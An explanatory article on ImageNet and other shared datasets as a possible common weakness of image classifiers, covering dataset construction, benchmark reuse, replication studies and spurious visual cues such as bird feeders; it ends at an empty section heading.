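# ImageNet and other shared training datasets as a common weakness of image classifiers

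## What is ImageNet, and why do so many vision models share it?

ImageNet is a public collection of more than 14 million photographs, each labelled with something it shows. Computer scientists at Princeton University presented the first version in 2009. A portion of it covering 1,000 categories has since become the standard dataset for training computers to recognise objects and for measuring how well they do it. As a result, image-recognition systems with different designs and makers often share this dataset, which makes them easy to compare. Sharing it may also give them the same weaknesses, because a flaw in a shared corpus (a dataset that many separate developers use to train, pre-train or test their models) could turn up in every model that depends on it.

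### How a classifier learns from labelled pictures

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are random too. Training then runs through a large set of labeled pictures in small batches. For each batch, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the probability the network gives to the correct labels, then nudges all the weights in the direction that raises it. For N pictures x with labels y, the aim is to maximize the average of log p(y | x) over all N.

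That aim does not refer to objects, so any pattern in the pixels that helps to predict the label raises the score, whether it comes from the object, the background or the habits of photographers. If many of the hummingbirds in a dataset are hovering at a feeder, a network can raise its score by treating the feeder as evidence of a hummingbird. A cue like this, which goes with a class in the dataset but is not part of the object, is called a spurious feature. Relying on it does no visible harm while new images resemble the training images. A difference between the images a model was trained on and those it is later given is called a distribution shift. The new images might come from other countries or other cameras, or show birds in a forest. A network that relied on the feeder is then likely to miss the bird.

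### Building the collection

*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its categories from WordNet, an English database that groups words with the same meaning into "synonym sets". WordNet arranges these sets in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. It has about 80,000 noun sets, including some offensive words for people. The researchers planned to illustrate most of the noun sets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each.

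The team searched for each category's synonyms on several image search engines. Each query returned at most a few hundred to a thousand results, so the team added more queries. WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, so the team searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had over 10,000 candidate images per category on average. By the estimate the team relied on, only about one search result in ten showed the right thing.

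Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the candidate pictures. They were shown the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each picture contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, with the number of votes depending on how hard the category was. At least ten people voted on each picture in an initial sample from every category, and the team used the results to make a table of how reliable different vote counts were. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that the picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. Workers then voted on the remaining candidates until each reached a set level of confidence.

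A separate group of people checked 80 categories and found 99.7% of the pictures correct. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, got the same figure when they found five errors in 1,500 test pictures. Later auditors have counted far more mistakes, partly because the original workers judged whether a picture contained, say, a whippet, rather than which label suited it best. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, point out that the search query typically determined the label, which often doesn't match the most prominent object. One example is a photograph labelled "computer mouse" that also shows a keyboard, a mobile phone and a desk, all of which have their own ImageNet classes.

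The same voting procedure could not remove spurious features. A photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder does show a hummingbird, so every honest voter would have accepted it. If people mostly photograph hummingbirds at feeders, and search engines mostly return such photographs, then most of the dataset's hummingbird images will include feeders, even though all the labels are correct.

The full collection is now called ImageNet-21k. The smaller ImageNet-1k began as the dataset for an annual competition that ran from 2010 to 2017. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how the organisers first drew 1,000 categories at random, removed obscure ones by hand, and made sure that no category contained another. In 2011 they replaced 321 categories, including some that were hard to locate within a picture, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 more with dog breeds to test fine distinctions.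 The list has not changed since and includes 120 dog breeds.

| Set | Classes | Images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 21,841 | 14,197,122 | about 650 on average |
| ImageNet-1k, training | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 732 to 1,300 |
| ImageNet-1k, validation | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |
| ImageNet-1k, test | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |

The organisers have kept the labels of the test images secret since 2011, so researchers usually report scores on the 50,000 validation images. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's top-ranked class matches the label. The competition used a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only if the right label is not among the model's five highest-ranked classes.

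ImageNet (2012) lists a top-5 error of 15.3% for the winners of the 2012 contest, a team from the University of Toronto, and 26.2% for the next team. The runners-up had combined visual features designed by hand. The Toronto entry, now known as AlexNet, was a neural network with 60 million weights that had learned its features from the training images. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton report training it for five to six days on two graphics cards. In an epilogue to a later reprint, they recall that most of the field switched to deep neural networks within a year or two, and they call the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". By 2015 the winning error was 3.57%, below the roughly 5% that *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives for a trained human. The classification contest ended in 2017 with the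 error at 2.25%, but the dataset stayed in use.

### Training on it, starting from it, being tested on it

The ImageNet project says on its website that it built the collection because researchers wanted an agreed benchmark for naming objects and needed more training data. Models have come to depend on ImageNet in three ways, which may not carry the same risk.

The most direct way to use ImageNet is to train a network on it from random weights, as the Toronto team did with most of the networks in its entry. Such a network learns about the visual world only from these pictures, and it also learns whatever regularities they happen to contain.

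Far more systems depend on ImageNet indirectly. A manufacturer that wants to spot defects in rubber rings may have very few labelled pictures. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues, 2026) uses one such dataset with 158 training images, hardly enough to set millions of weights from scratch. Developers in this position take a network already trained on a large general dataset (pre-training) and continue training it on their own small one (fine-tuning). They can let all the weights change, or freeze the inherited ones and train only the parts they add for their task. AlexNet's winning entry already used this method. It averaged the outputs of seven networks, two of which were pre-trained on the whole of ImageNet, which had about 15 million images at the time, and then fine-tuned on the competition's 1,000 classes.

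*Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (2026), a survey of systems that name several things in one picture, finds that most of them build on networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Systems that locate or outline objects are also commonly built around a classification network, which is why *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) describes changes in classifiers as having "ripple effects" across computer vision. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, lists 22.9 million downloads in a month for one small classifier trained on ImageNet-1k. Automated systems download the same file repeatedly, so the number of users must be much smaller, but the model is clearly still in use.

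Newer starting points have not fully replaced ImageNet. Gharbage and colleagues compared networks pre-trained on ImageNet labels with networks derived from DINOv3, a model that learned from many more web images, without labels. DINOv3 had no clear advantage when the inherited weights were frozen, but it did better on ordinary colour photographs when all the weights could change. On X-ray images of metal castings, the ImageNet networks did better in both conditions. Developers may therefore have good practical reasons to keep using ImageNet, at least for some tasks.

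Finally, a model can depend on ImageNet through testing alone. Volkov and colleagues write that researchers in visual recognition still report ImageNet-1k top-1 accuracy more often than any other score, even now that many models train on billions of images from the web. They cite recent work in support but give no count of their own. Testing influences which designs researchers publish, keep and copy, so habits that raise ImageNet scores could spread even among models that never trained on its images. This dependence is looser than training on ImageNet, so its effect on models is probably weaker.

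### How concentrated the use of datasets is

Reliance on a few datasets is common across machine learning. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured it with data from Papers With Code, a catalogue of research papers and the datasets they use. They took 133 research tasks, such as image generation or face recognition, and calculated for each one the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes:

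G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of times papers on the task used dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses. A value of 0 means that researchers used all the datasets equally often, and a value near 1 means that a single dataset accounted for almost all use. By 2020 the median value across tasks was 0.60, close to the value for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's data. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the value rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. Computer vision tasks followed the general trend.

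The evidence that dataset use has become more concentrated is stronger than the evidence for how concentrated it is. Koch and colleagues checked their findings with a different measure of evenness, on which 1 means perfectly equal use. The median task scored 0.69, which they call fairly high, but this measure also showed concentration growing over time.

They also found that datasets from twelve institutions accounted for over half of all recorded uses. In half of the vision tasks, datasets made for other tasks accounted for at least 71.9% of dataset use. ImageNet's makers, for example, meant it for recognising and locating objects, but researchers now also use it to evaluate programs that generate images. Only 7.49% of the image-generation papers in the catalogue used a dataset made for image generation.

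These figures stop in mid-2021 and pool all datasets together, so they do not show ImageNet's own share, then or now. Papers With Code also covered only 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, though the papers it covered drew 89.3% of the citations.

Koch and colleagues see both benefits and drawbacks in concentration on a few datasets. A well-funded institution can pay for a large dataset once, and poorer groups can then compete on it. A single agreed score also lets the whole field see quickly which ideas work. But concentration rewards researchers for reusing familiar datasets, and models can score well by using "shortcuts", cues that predict the label in the benchmark without reflecting what the task is about.

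### The claim, link by link

The suspicion that shared datasets are a common weakness rests on a chain of three claims:

1. The dataset contains regularities that a model can exploit but that do not hold in general.
2. Models with different designs and makers learn the same ones.
3. As a result, these models fail on the same images, or fall to the same attack.

These attacks use adversarial examples, which are deliberately altered images that a model misclassifies, though the change is often too slight for a person to notice. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model could make such an image using a freely available ImageNet model and hope that the target misclassifies it too.

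Joint failure would make a second classifier less useful as a check on the first. Suppose that each misreads one image in ten. If their errors are independent, both misread the same image only one time in a hundred. If they err on exactly the same images, both are wrong one time in ten, and the second is useless as a check. An organisation that bought its two classifiers from different companies might not know which case applied.

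Networks trained on ImageNet may not share a weakness, even if the dataset contains a misleading pattern. If many of its hummingbird pictures include a feeder, one network may come to rely on the feeder and another on the beak, because networks differ in their structure, their random starting weights and how their makers crop, mirror and recolour the training pictures. Even if two networks both learn to use the feeder as a cue, they may still recognise a hummingbird without one because they also learned many other cues.

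Classifiers can also fail on the same images for reasons other than a shared dataset. A blurred photograph of a distant bird is hard for any classifier, whatever it was trained on, and many networks share most of their structure as well as their data. Finding that ImageNet models make the same mistakes is therefore not enough to show that ImageNet is the cause. Researchers also need to know whether models of similar design and accuracy make different mistakes when trained on different images.

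## Has testing everything on one dataset distorted the comparisons?

If two research groups test their classifiers on different photographs, neither can tell whose classifier is better, because one group may have had easier photographs. Face-recognition researchers had this problem until the 1990s. Few of them reported results on a common database before FERET, a US government programme, supplied one (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*). ImageNet provides a common test for object recognition. Researchers run their models on the same 50,000 validation images and report the same metric, and anyone who has the model can repeat the test. The set is also large enough to separate models with close scores, since a score near 78% has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

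That margin is valid only if nobody used the test images to choose the model, and in practice researchers do. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) points out that developers measure progress on the validation images while still working on a model. They keep changes that raise the score, and some of those changes will have helped only on those particular images. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, lists this among the critics' complaints, along with Goodhart's law, the warning that a statistic becomes less trustworthy once people compete on it.

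In theory, the distortion could be large. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compares two cases. If researchers fix k models before looking at n test images, the largest error in any of the k scores is on the order of √(log k / n). If they choose each model in light of earlier scores, the error can reach the order of √(k / n). An extreme example is to generate many random guessers, keep those that beat chance on the test set, and let them vote. The vote scores well on these images but no better than chance on new ones. For 1,000 models and 50,000 images, ignoring constants, the first formula gives about 1.2 percentage points and the second about 14. An error of 14 points would be about half the progress between AlexNet in 2012 and the best models of 2018.

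### Rebuilding the test set

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new test images in the same way as the old ones and running existing models on them. They took photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had also supplied images for ImageNet, and kept only those uploaded at around the same time as the originals. As with ImageNet, Mechanical Turk workers sorted the pictures. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who accepted it is its "selection frequency". The workers also judged some of the original validation images, so the team could draw ten new pictures per class with a spread of selection frequencies that matched the original's. The resulting 10,000 images are called ImageNetV2.

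Every model did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Original top-1 accuracy | ImageNetV2 top-1 accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

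A straight line fits the results well: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points. A model that was one point better on the old images was therefore about 1.1 points better on the new ones.

Chance cannot explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. Overfitting to the old test set is also unlikely to explain it. The newest models had the most opportunity to adapt to that set, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. Recht and colleagues concede that they would have missed overfitting that affected every model about equally.

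"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concluded that the pictures in its new test set were harder than the originals, and found that small choices in selecting them had a large effect. Using the ten pictures per class with the highest selection frequencies (the share of labelers who matched a picture to its class) moved the average change in accuracy from the original test set from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 2.1. Both new sets had correct labels and came from the same pool. The 14-point difference between them is about as large as the gap between the best and worst neural networks tested, leaving out AlexNet and a few models designed to match it.

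Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop in accuracy to the way the team had matched selection frequencies, which left the new pictures harder than the originals. Ten votes give only a rough measure of how readily people recognise a picture. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times and keep only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles have identical records, but the fair coins will still land tails about half the time in later flips. The Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, and some got high scores from ten workers by luck. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a similar filter years earlier, so their high scores were more often accurate.

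Engstrom and colleagues describe this with a simplified model. With n votes per picture, a fraction n / (n + α + β) of the new set has the intended spread of selection frequencies, where α and β describe the shape of the unfiltered pool. The rest of the new set looks like that pool. If α and β are both 2 and n is 10, the unfiltered part makes up 29% of the new set, and it approaches zero only as n grows without limit.

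Engstrom and colleagues then collected 40 new votes per picture. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. The new votes gave 85.2% and 80.7%, so the new images were in fact less recognisable. Correcting for the bias explained all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of an average drop of 11.7 points in accuracy. The slope of the line fell to 1.01, give or take 0.09. The newer models' apparent extra advantage on new images may therefore be an artefact, but there is still no sign that their gains shrink on new images. The remaining 3.6 points could come from overfitting, other differences between the two sets of pictures, or quirks of the crowd workers that the correction left out.

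The correction explains how harder pictures got into ImageNetV2, but it doesn't justify the models' lower scores on them. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports scores for five people on both sets, using a measure that allows several correct labels per image. Four of them scored less than a point lower on ImageNetV2, and one scored half a point higher. On the same measure, ResNet-50, a widely used network, lost 8.4 points, and a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures lost 5.9. The pictures that hurried crowd workers tend to pass over therefore seem to lower the networks' accuracy but hardly affect that of careful people.

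### Why the ranking survived

Mania and colleagues suggest that one reason years of reuse did so little harm is that the models are so similar. If a thousand teams submitted exact copies of one model, testing them all would create no more chances of a lucky score than testing one. Real models are not copies, but they are more alike than their accuracies suggest. Across all pairs of 66 models from the ImageNetV2 study, both models were right or both were wrong on an average of 85% of images. The average would have been 62% if models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently.

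When two models tend to get the same images right and wrong, chance is less likely to rank the worse one higher. Suppose two models with the same true accuracy are tested on the same 50,000 images. Their scores can differ only because of images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models agree on 62% of images, there are 19,000 of these, and the typical chance difference between the scores is √19,000 / 50,000, or 0.28 percentage points. If they agree on 85%, there are 7,500, and the typical difference is 0.17 points.

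It is less certain how much of the observed stability this similarity explains. For models chosen in advance, Mania and colleagues calculate that it roughly quadruples the number that researchers can safely test. Even without it, the standard guarantee covers about 257,000 models at a tolerance of one percentage point. The case is harder when earlier scores guide later choices, and their proof then needs further assumptions about how similar the models are. Other mechanisms may also help. Recht and colleagues mention one proposed by Blum and Hardt, in which researchers learn little about the test set from each attempt if they react only to models that beat the record.

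The similarity that steadies the ranking has a cost, however. All 66 models misclassified the same 4.7% of test images. With independent errors at their average rate of 24.4%, there would almost certainly be no such image. Some of the 4.7% probably have wrong labels, in which case the models may all have been right. The rest are real shared failures, though the figure cannot show where they come from, since these models have both their training data and much of their design in common. (Separating the two takes a measure such as error consistency, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce.)

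An image that every model gets wrong lowers every score equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. A benchmark can therefore rank models correctly for years while all of them have the same weakness. The stable rankings on ImageNetV2 are therefore not evidence against ImageNet being a common weakness, and the similarity between models that helps explain them is slight evidence for it.

### Pictures that are unlike ImageNet's

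The makers of ImageNetV2 tried to match ImageNet as closely as possible. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues designed *ObjectNet* (2019) to avoid the habits that ImageNet's photographers share. They asked crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, following random instructions for where to place each object, how to turn it and what angle to photograph it from, so a chair might be lying on its side in a bathroom. The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. It has no training images, and its licence forbids using it to adjust a model.

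On the shared classes, six ImageNet models from AlexNet to PNASNet-5 lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy. Their ranking stayed roughly the same, and newer models did better on both datasets, but the gap between the datasets remained large for all six. Nobody could have estimated its size from the ImageNet scores, which had risen for six years.

Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, showed that part of the gap arises because many of the photographs show several objects, whereas the models are designed to identify one. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and gave the models only what was inside it. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over his own runs on whole images, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. Those whole-image runs had scored lower than Barbu and colleagues' published ones, so the gain over the published figures was only 10 to 15 points. Even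 on his most generous estimate, a gap of at least 15 points remains. He also found some wrong labels, and some objects that he thought people would struggle to name.

A manufacturer or hospital, though, would normally fine-tune an ImageNet model on its own pictures rather than use it as it stands, so the practical question is whether a better ImageNet model makes a better starting point. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 models, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that experts had each collected for a particular task. Across that whole range, better ImageNet models mostly did better on the new task too, but most of the benefit disappeared among the models above 70%. The table gives the slope for the models above 70%, meaning the points gained on the task (on a scale of 0 to 100) for each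 extra point on ImageNet.

| Task | Slope |
|---|---|
| Identifying proteins in microscope images | 0.29 |
| Naming animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma in photographs of skin | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.01 |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | 0.00 |

A flat slope might only mean that a task is too easy to show differences between models. That is probably true of the satellite images, where nearly every model scored above 98.5%, but the eye disease dataset left room for improvement. The winner of its public competition scored 0.936 on a measure of agreement with doctors' grades. Fang and colleagues gained at least 0.03 on this measure by using larger pictures, more training data and more random changes to the pictures during training. Switching to the deeper ResNet-152, which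 scores higher on ImageNet, did not help further. It reached 0.890 with these improvements, compared with 0.896 for ResNet-50.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues had reported the opposite, that gains on ImageNet carried over consistently to twelve other benchmarks. Fang and colleagues found that all twelve consisted of pictures gathered from the web, often through keyword searches, as ImageNet's were. When they repeated one of the twelve tests with their own methods, they found the same strong link, so a difference in procedure does not explain the disagreement. Their explanation is that progress on ImageNet carries over to other web pictures but much less reliably to pictures from other sources. The protein images fit this explanation poorly, because they look nothing like ImageNet's pictures yet showed the largest gains.

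Later results fit this division fairly well. *BioBench* (2025) compared 46 newer models on three ecology tasks: identifying rare species, recognising behaviour in drone videos and measuring the traits of specimens. ImageNet accuracy stopped predicting success on these tasks once models passed 75%, close to where Fang and colleagues had seen the benefit fade.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), however, built a dataset, *ImageNot*, as large as ImageNet but as different from it as they could make it, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. This conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to, because ImageNot also consists of web pictures and its ranking covers the large improvements between generations of models, which Fang and colleagues also saw carry over. The result also means that the designs themselves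 are not specially fitted to ImageNet's pictures, whatever a network may pick up from those pictures during training.

### What a score on ImageNet can stand for

Raji and colleagues question ImageNet's construct validity, meaning whether it measures what people take it to measure, and no replication could settle that question. They compare it to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms with names like "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", and its last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that a finite collection of pictures likewise cannot cover vision in general, even if more pictures are added.

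They argue that ImageNet's makers took its classes from WordNet, which had a different purpose, whereas a test of general vision would have classes chosen from some theory of what seeing involves. They also argue that a single percentage doesn't show how much an error matters. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more. Finally, they argue that people outside research take the scores at face value, and give the example of the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better.

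The position paper by Raji and colleagues contains no experiments, but ObjectNet and the six real-world datasets support its central point. A model's 80% accuracy on ImageNet is a poor guide to how often it will be right elsewhere. The paper barely challenges comparisons between models, and Raji and colleagues say they do not deny that benchmarks are useful. They want tests of specific, well-described tasks, along with audits and close study of models' errors.

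Defenders of common benchmarks tend to argue that they are more reliable for ranking models than for estimating error rates. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet scores are poor evidence of a model's error rate on other images but fairly good evidence of which model is better. In its account of Hardt's book, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". This is a reasonable defence of using ImageNet to choose between designs, but a hospital that wants to know how often its system will be wrong needs better evidence than an ImageNet score.

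ImageNet may be becoming less useful even for ranking the best models. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) found that people could not, on average, tell the best models' answers from ImageNet's labels, and *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that people had come to prefer the models' answers. When the labels are no better than the models' answers, a higher score could reflect either better classification or a closer fit to the labels' mistakes.

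As a modest remedy, Fang and colleagues suggest reporting a model's average score on their six datasets alongside its ImageNet accuracy. For each dataset, they tested whether a model's average on the other five helped predict its score after accounting for ImageNet accuracy. It did for all of them except the satellite images, where there was almost nothing left to predict. This is surprising because the images of skin, leaves and proteins and the camera-trap photos have little visually in common.

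## Which misleading visual patterns do models learn from ImageNet?

An ImageNet score does not show which parts of a picture a model used to classify it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, point out that most of ImageNet's pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding one, and most of its butterfly pictures contain flowers. A network that had learned to recognise anglers and flowers would get many of these pictures right, and its score on the validation images would not reveal this because they come from the same collection.

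### How a feeder comes to mean "hummingbird"

A neural network processes a picture in layers, and by the last layer but one it has turned the pixels into a list of numbers called features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. The final layer holds a weight for every feature and class, and it adds up the weighted features to give each class a score:

score of class k = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

Here φⱼ(x) is the value of feature j for picture x, wₖⱼ is the weight of that feature for class k, and bₖ is a constant. The network then converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities.

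Suppose one feature, φⱼ(x), is high whenever a picture contains a bird feeder. Each training picture labelled "hummingbird" raises the feature's weight for "hummingbird" in proportion to (1 − p)φⱼ(x), where p is the probability the network gave to "hummingbird". Each picture with a different label lowers that weight in proportion to pφⱼ(x). Without a feeder in the picture, φⱼ(x) is near zero and the weight hardly changes. So only pictures of feeders with some other label could undo a false link between feeders and hummingbirds.

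In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a feeder in 15% of ImageNet-1k's hummingbird training pictures and part of one in another 15%, but none in any other class. Given the size of ImageNet-1k's classes, between 110 and 195 pictures with a clearly visible feeder train the network to associate feeders with hummingbirds, and no pictures from other classes weaken that association. The network also learns about beaks and wings from the hummingbird class, so when a picture shows both a bird and a feeder, both add to the hummingbird score. When a picture shows a feeder with no bird, the feeder alone can add enough to put "hummingbird" first. In some of the paper's examples, the networks classify a picture of a bee on a feeder as "hummingbird", although ImageNet-1k has a class for bees.

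Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful when it can trigger the class by itself, as a bird feeder does for "hummingbird". Test accuracy barely reflects this error, because "bird feeder" is not one of the 1,000 classes, so a picture of a feeder alone does not belong in the test set. Test accuracy reflects more of the errors between two classes that share a cue. Jets of water appear in pictures of both fountains and fireboats, but more often in those of fireboats, so networks mistake many fountains for fireboats.

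### Searching a network for its cues

Nobody can look through 1.28 million training pictures and guess which coincidences a network will pick up, so Singla and Feizi devised a way to search a trained network for them. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended this method to the whole of ImageNet-1k.

The method needs an adversarially trained network, which is one trained on pictures that a program keeps altering slightly to make the network fail. When researchers change a picture's pixels to maximise one feature of an ordinary network, the result is usually meaningless noise. An adversarially trained network resists noise, so the change has to be something a person can recognise, such as more flowers.

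For each class, a program picks the five features that contribute most to the class's score on average. A person then looks at the five training pictures in which a feature is highest, heatmaps of the regions that activate it, and copies of the pictures altered to strengthen it. The person marks the feature as "core" if it responds to the object and "spurious" if it doesn't. A feature that responds to flowers, for example, is core for "daisy" but spurious for "monarch butterfly". Singla and Feizi covered 232 classes. Wang and colleagues later covered all 1,000 and found 630 spurious features across 357 classes.

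To measure how much these cues matter, they then ranked the pictures within each class by "spuriosity". This score is the number of standard deviations by which a spurious feature exceeds its class mean, averaged over the class's spurious features. The top-ranked otters are in water and the bottom-ranked ones are on land. All 89 models tested were less accurate on the ten lowest-ranked validation pictures of each class than on the ten highest-ranked, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points.

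This gap varied much more between classes than between models, and the same classes often had large gaps. The correlation of class gaps between pairs of models averaged 0.69. Wang and colleagues infer that a model's spurious cues depend far more on its training data than on its training method. Their results are consistent with this inference but don't prove it, because an otter on land may also be smaller in the frame or half hidden in grass, and so harder for any classifier. Better evidence comes from the few models in the study trained on other data, the CLIP models, which learn from web pictures paired with captions. They did better on the low-ranked pictures than their accuracy on the high-ranked ones would predict. But CLIP differs from the other models in its training method as well as its data.

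In about 16% of the classes, the gap was reversed. Models were 54 points less accurate on car wheel pictures that showed a lot of the car, presumably because the bodywork raised the scores of ImageNet's car classes.

This search missed the hummingbird feeder. One reason may be that 2,048 features have to serve 1,000 classes, so a single feature often responds to different things in different classes. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for combinations of features, one class at a time:

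1. For every training picture of a class, they multiplied each feature by its weight for that class. This gives 2,048 contributions, which add up to the score apart from the constant.
2. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find combinations of contributions that rise and fall together across the class. The score is then a sum of component contributions α₁(x) + α₂(x) + … plus a constant. One of the hummingbird components is high in the pictures with feeders.
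3. Starting from a plain grey image, they adjusted the pixels to make one component as high as possible. For the feeder component, the result resembles a feeder without a bird.
4. From the 128 components that varied most, they kept the ten whose generated images received the highest probability for the class.
5. A person marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five strongest training pictures all contained that thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object.

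One researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the list, it contained 322 spurious features in 233 classes. This is fewer than Wang and colleagues found, mainly because the test is stricter: the model must assign a high probability to the class when the generated image doesn't contain the object. Neither total is a full count, since both depend on a few people's judgement and on what one adversarially trained network learned.

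### Spurious ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues found these cues using one unusual network, so they tested whether ordinary networks rely on them too. They sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, another public collection, by the strength of each spurious component. Near the top of the list for "freight car", they found 179 pictures of graffiti that contained no freight car but were labelled "freight car" by four different networks. For "hummingbird", they found 77 such pictures with no hummingbird. Many showed red flowers rather than hummingbird feeders, because OpenImages has few pictures of feeders.

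The Spurious ImageNet test set has 75 pictures for each of 100 misleading cues. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four networks had to give it the wrong class. A model's score for a class is the chance that it gives a random validation picture of the real object a higher probability for that class than a random picture of the cue alone. A model that ignored the cue should score 1, and 0.5 is chance level. The adversarially trained network scored 0.279 for "flagpole", where the cue is the US flag, so in about 72% of pairs it gave a flag without a pole a higher flagpole probability than a real flagpole.

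Ordinary networks did better, but every one trained only on ImageNet-1k had the problem. Their averages over the 100 classes ranged from 0.748 to 0.882. Transformers, a newer design from language processing, had no clear advantage over convolutional networks, the older family that includes AlexNet and ResNet-50.

Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the fault lies mainly in the training set, but the spread of the scores suggests that the classifiers matter more than they allow. ResNet-50 scored 0.851, while ResNet-101, a deeper version with slightly higher ImageNet accuracy, scored only 0.748. Networks trained on the same images evidently differ a good deal in how heavily they depend on the misleading cues those images contain.

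Training on ImageNet-21k tests the dataset's role more directly, because its classes include "bird feeder", "flag" and "eucalyptus" (a cue for "koala"). Training on pictures labeled "bird feeder" should reduce the weight a model gives to feeders when it predicts "hummingbird". The table gives average scores for three designs.

| Design | Trained on ImageNet-1k only | Trained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k | Trained on ImageNet-21k only |
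|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-L | 0.851 | 0.893 | 0.929 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 | 0.943 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 | 0.931 |

Training on the larger ImageNet-21k helped all three, but fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k removed part of the gain, perhaps because feeders then appeared only with hummingbirds again. Some transformers did not follow this pattern. The small version of DeiT3 gained nothing from ImageNet-21k, and Swin-B improved during fine-tuning, from 0.808 to 0.877. The classes "flagpole" and "bookshop" remained badly affected even after training on ImageNet-21k. It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the extra labels, since ImageNet-21k also has about eleven times as many pictures, and networks pre-trained on very large web collections reached similar scores.

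The test set is itself biased because it includes only pictures that fooled at least two of four particular networks, so the scores don't measure how often a lone feeder would fool a network in use. Neuhaus and colleagues ran a small check without this filter, collecting ten pictures each of feeders, of buildings and canals without gondolas, and of US flags without poles. The adversarially trained network gave the false class for six of the feeder pictures, eight of the building and canal pictures, and seven of the flag pictures. These rates are high, but this network depends on such cues more than any of the ordinary networks do.

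### Backgrounds

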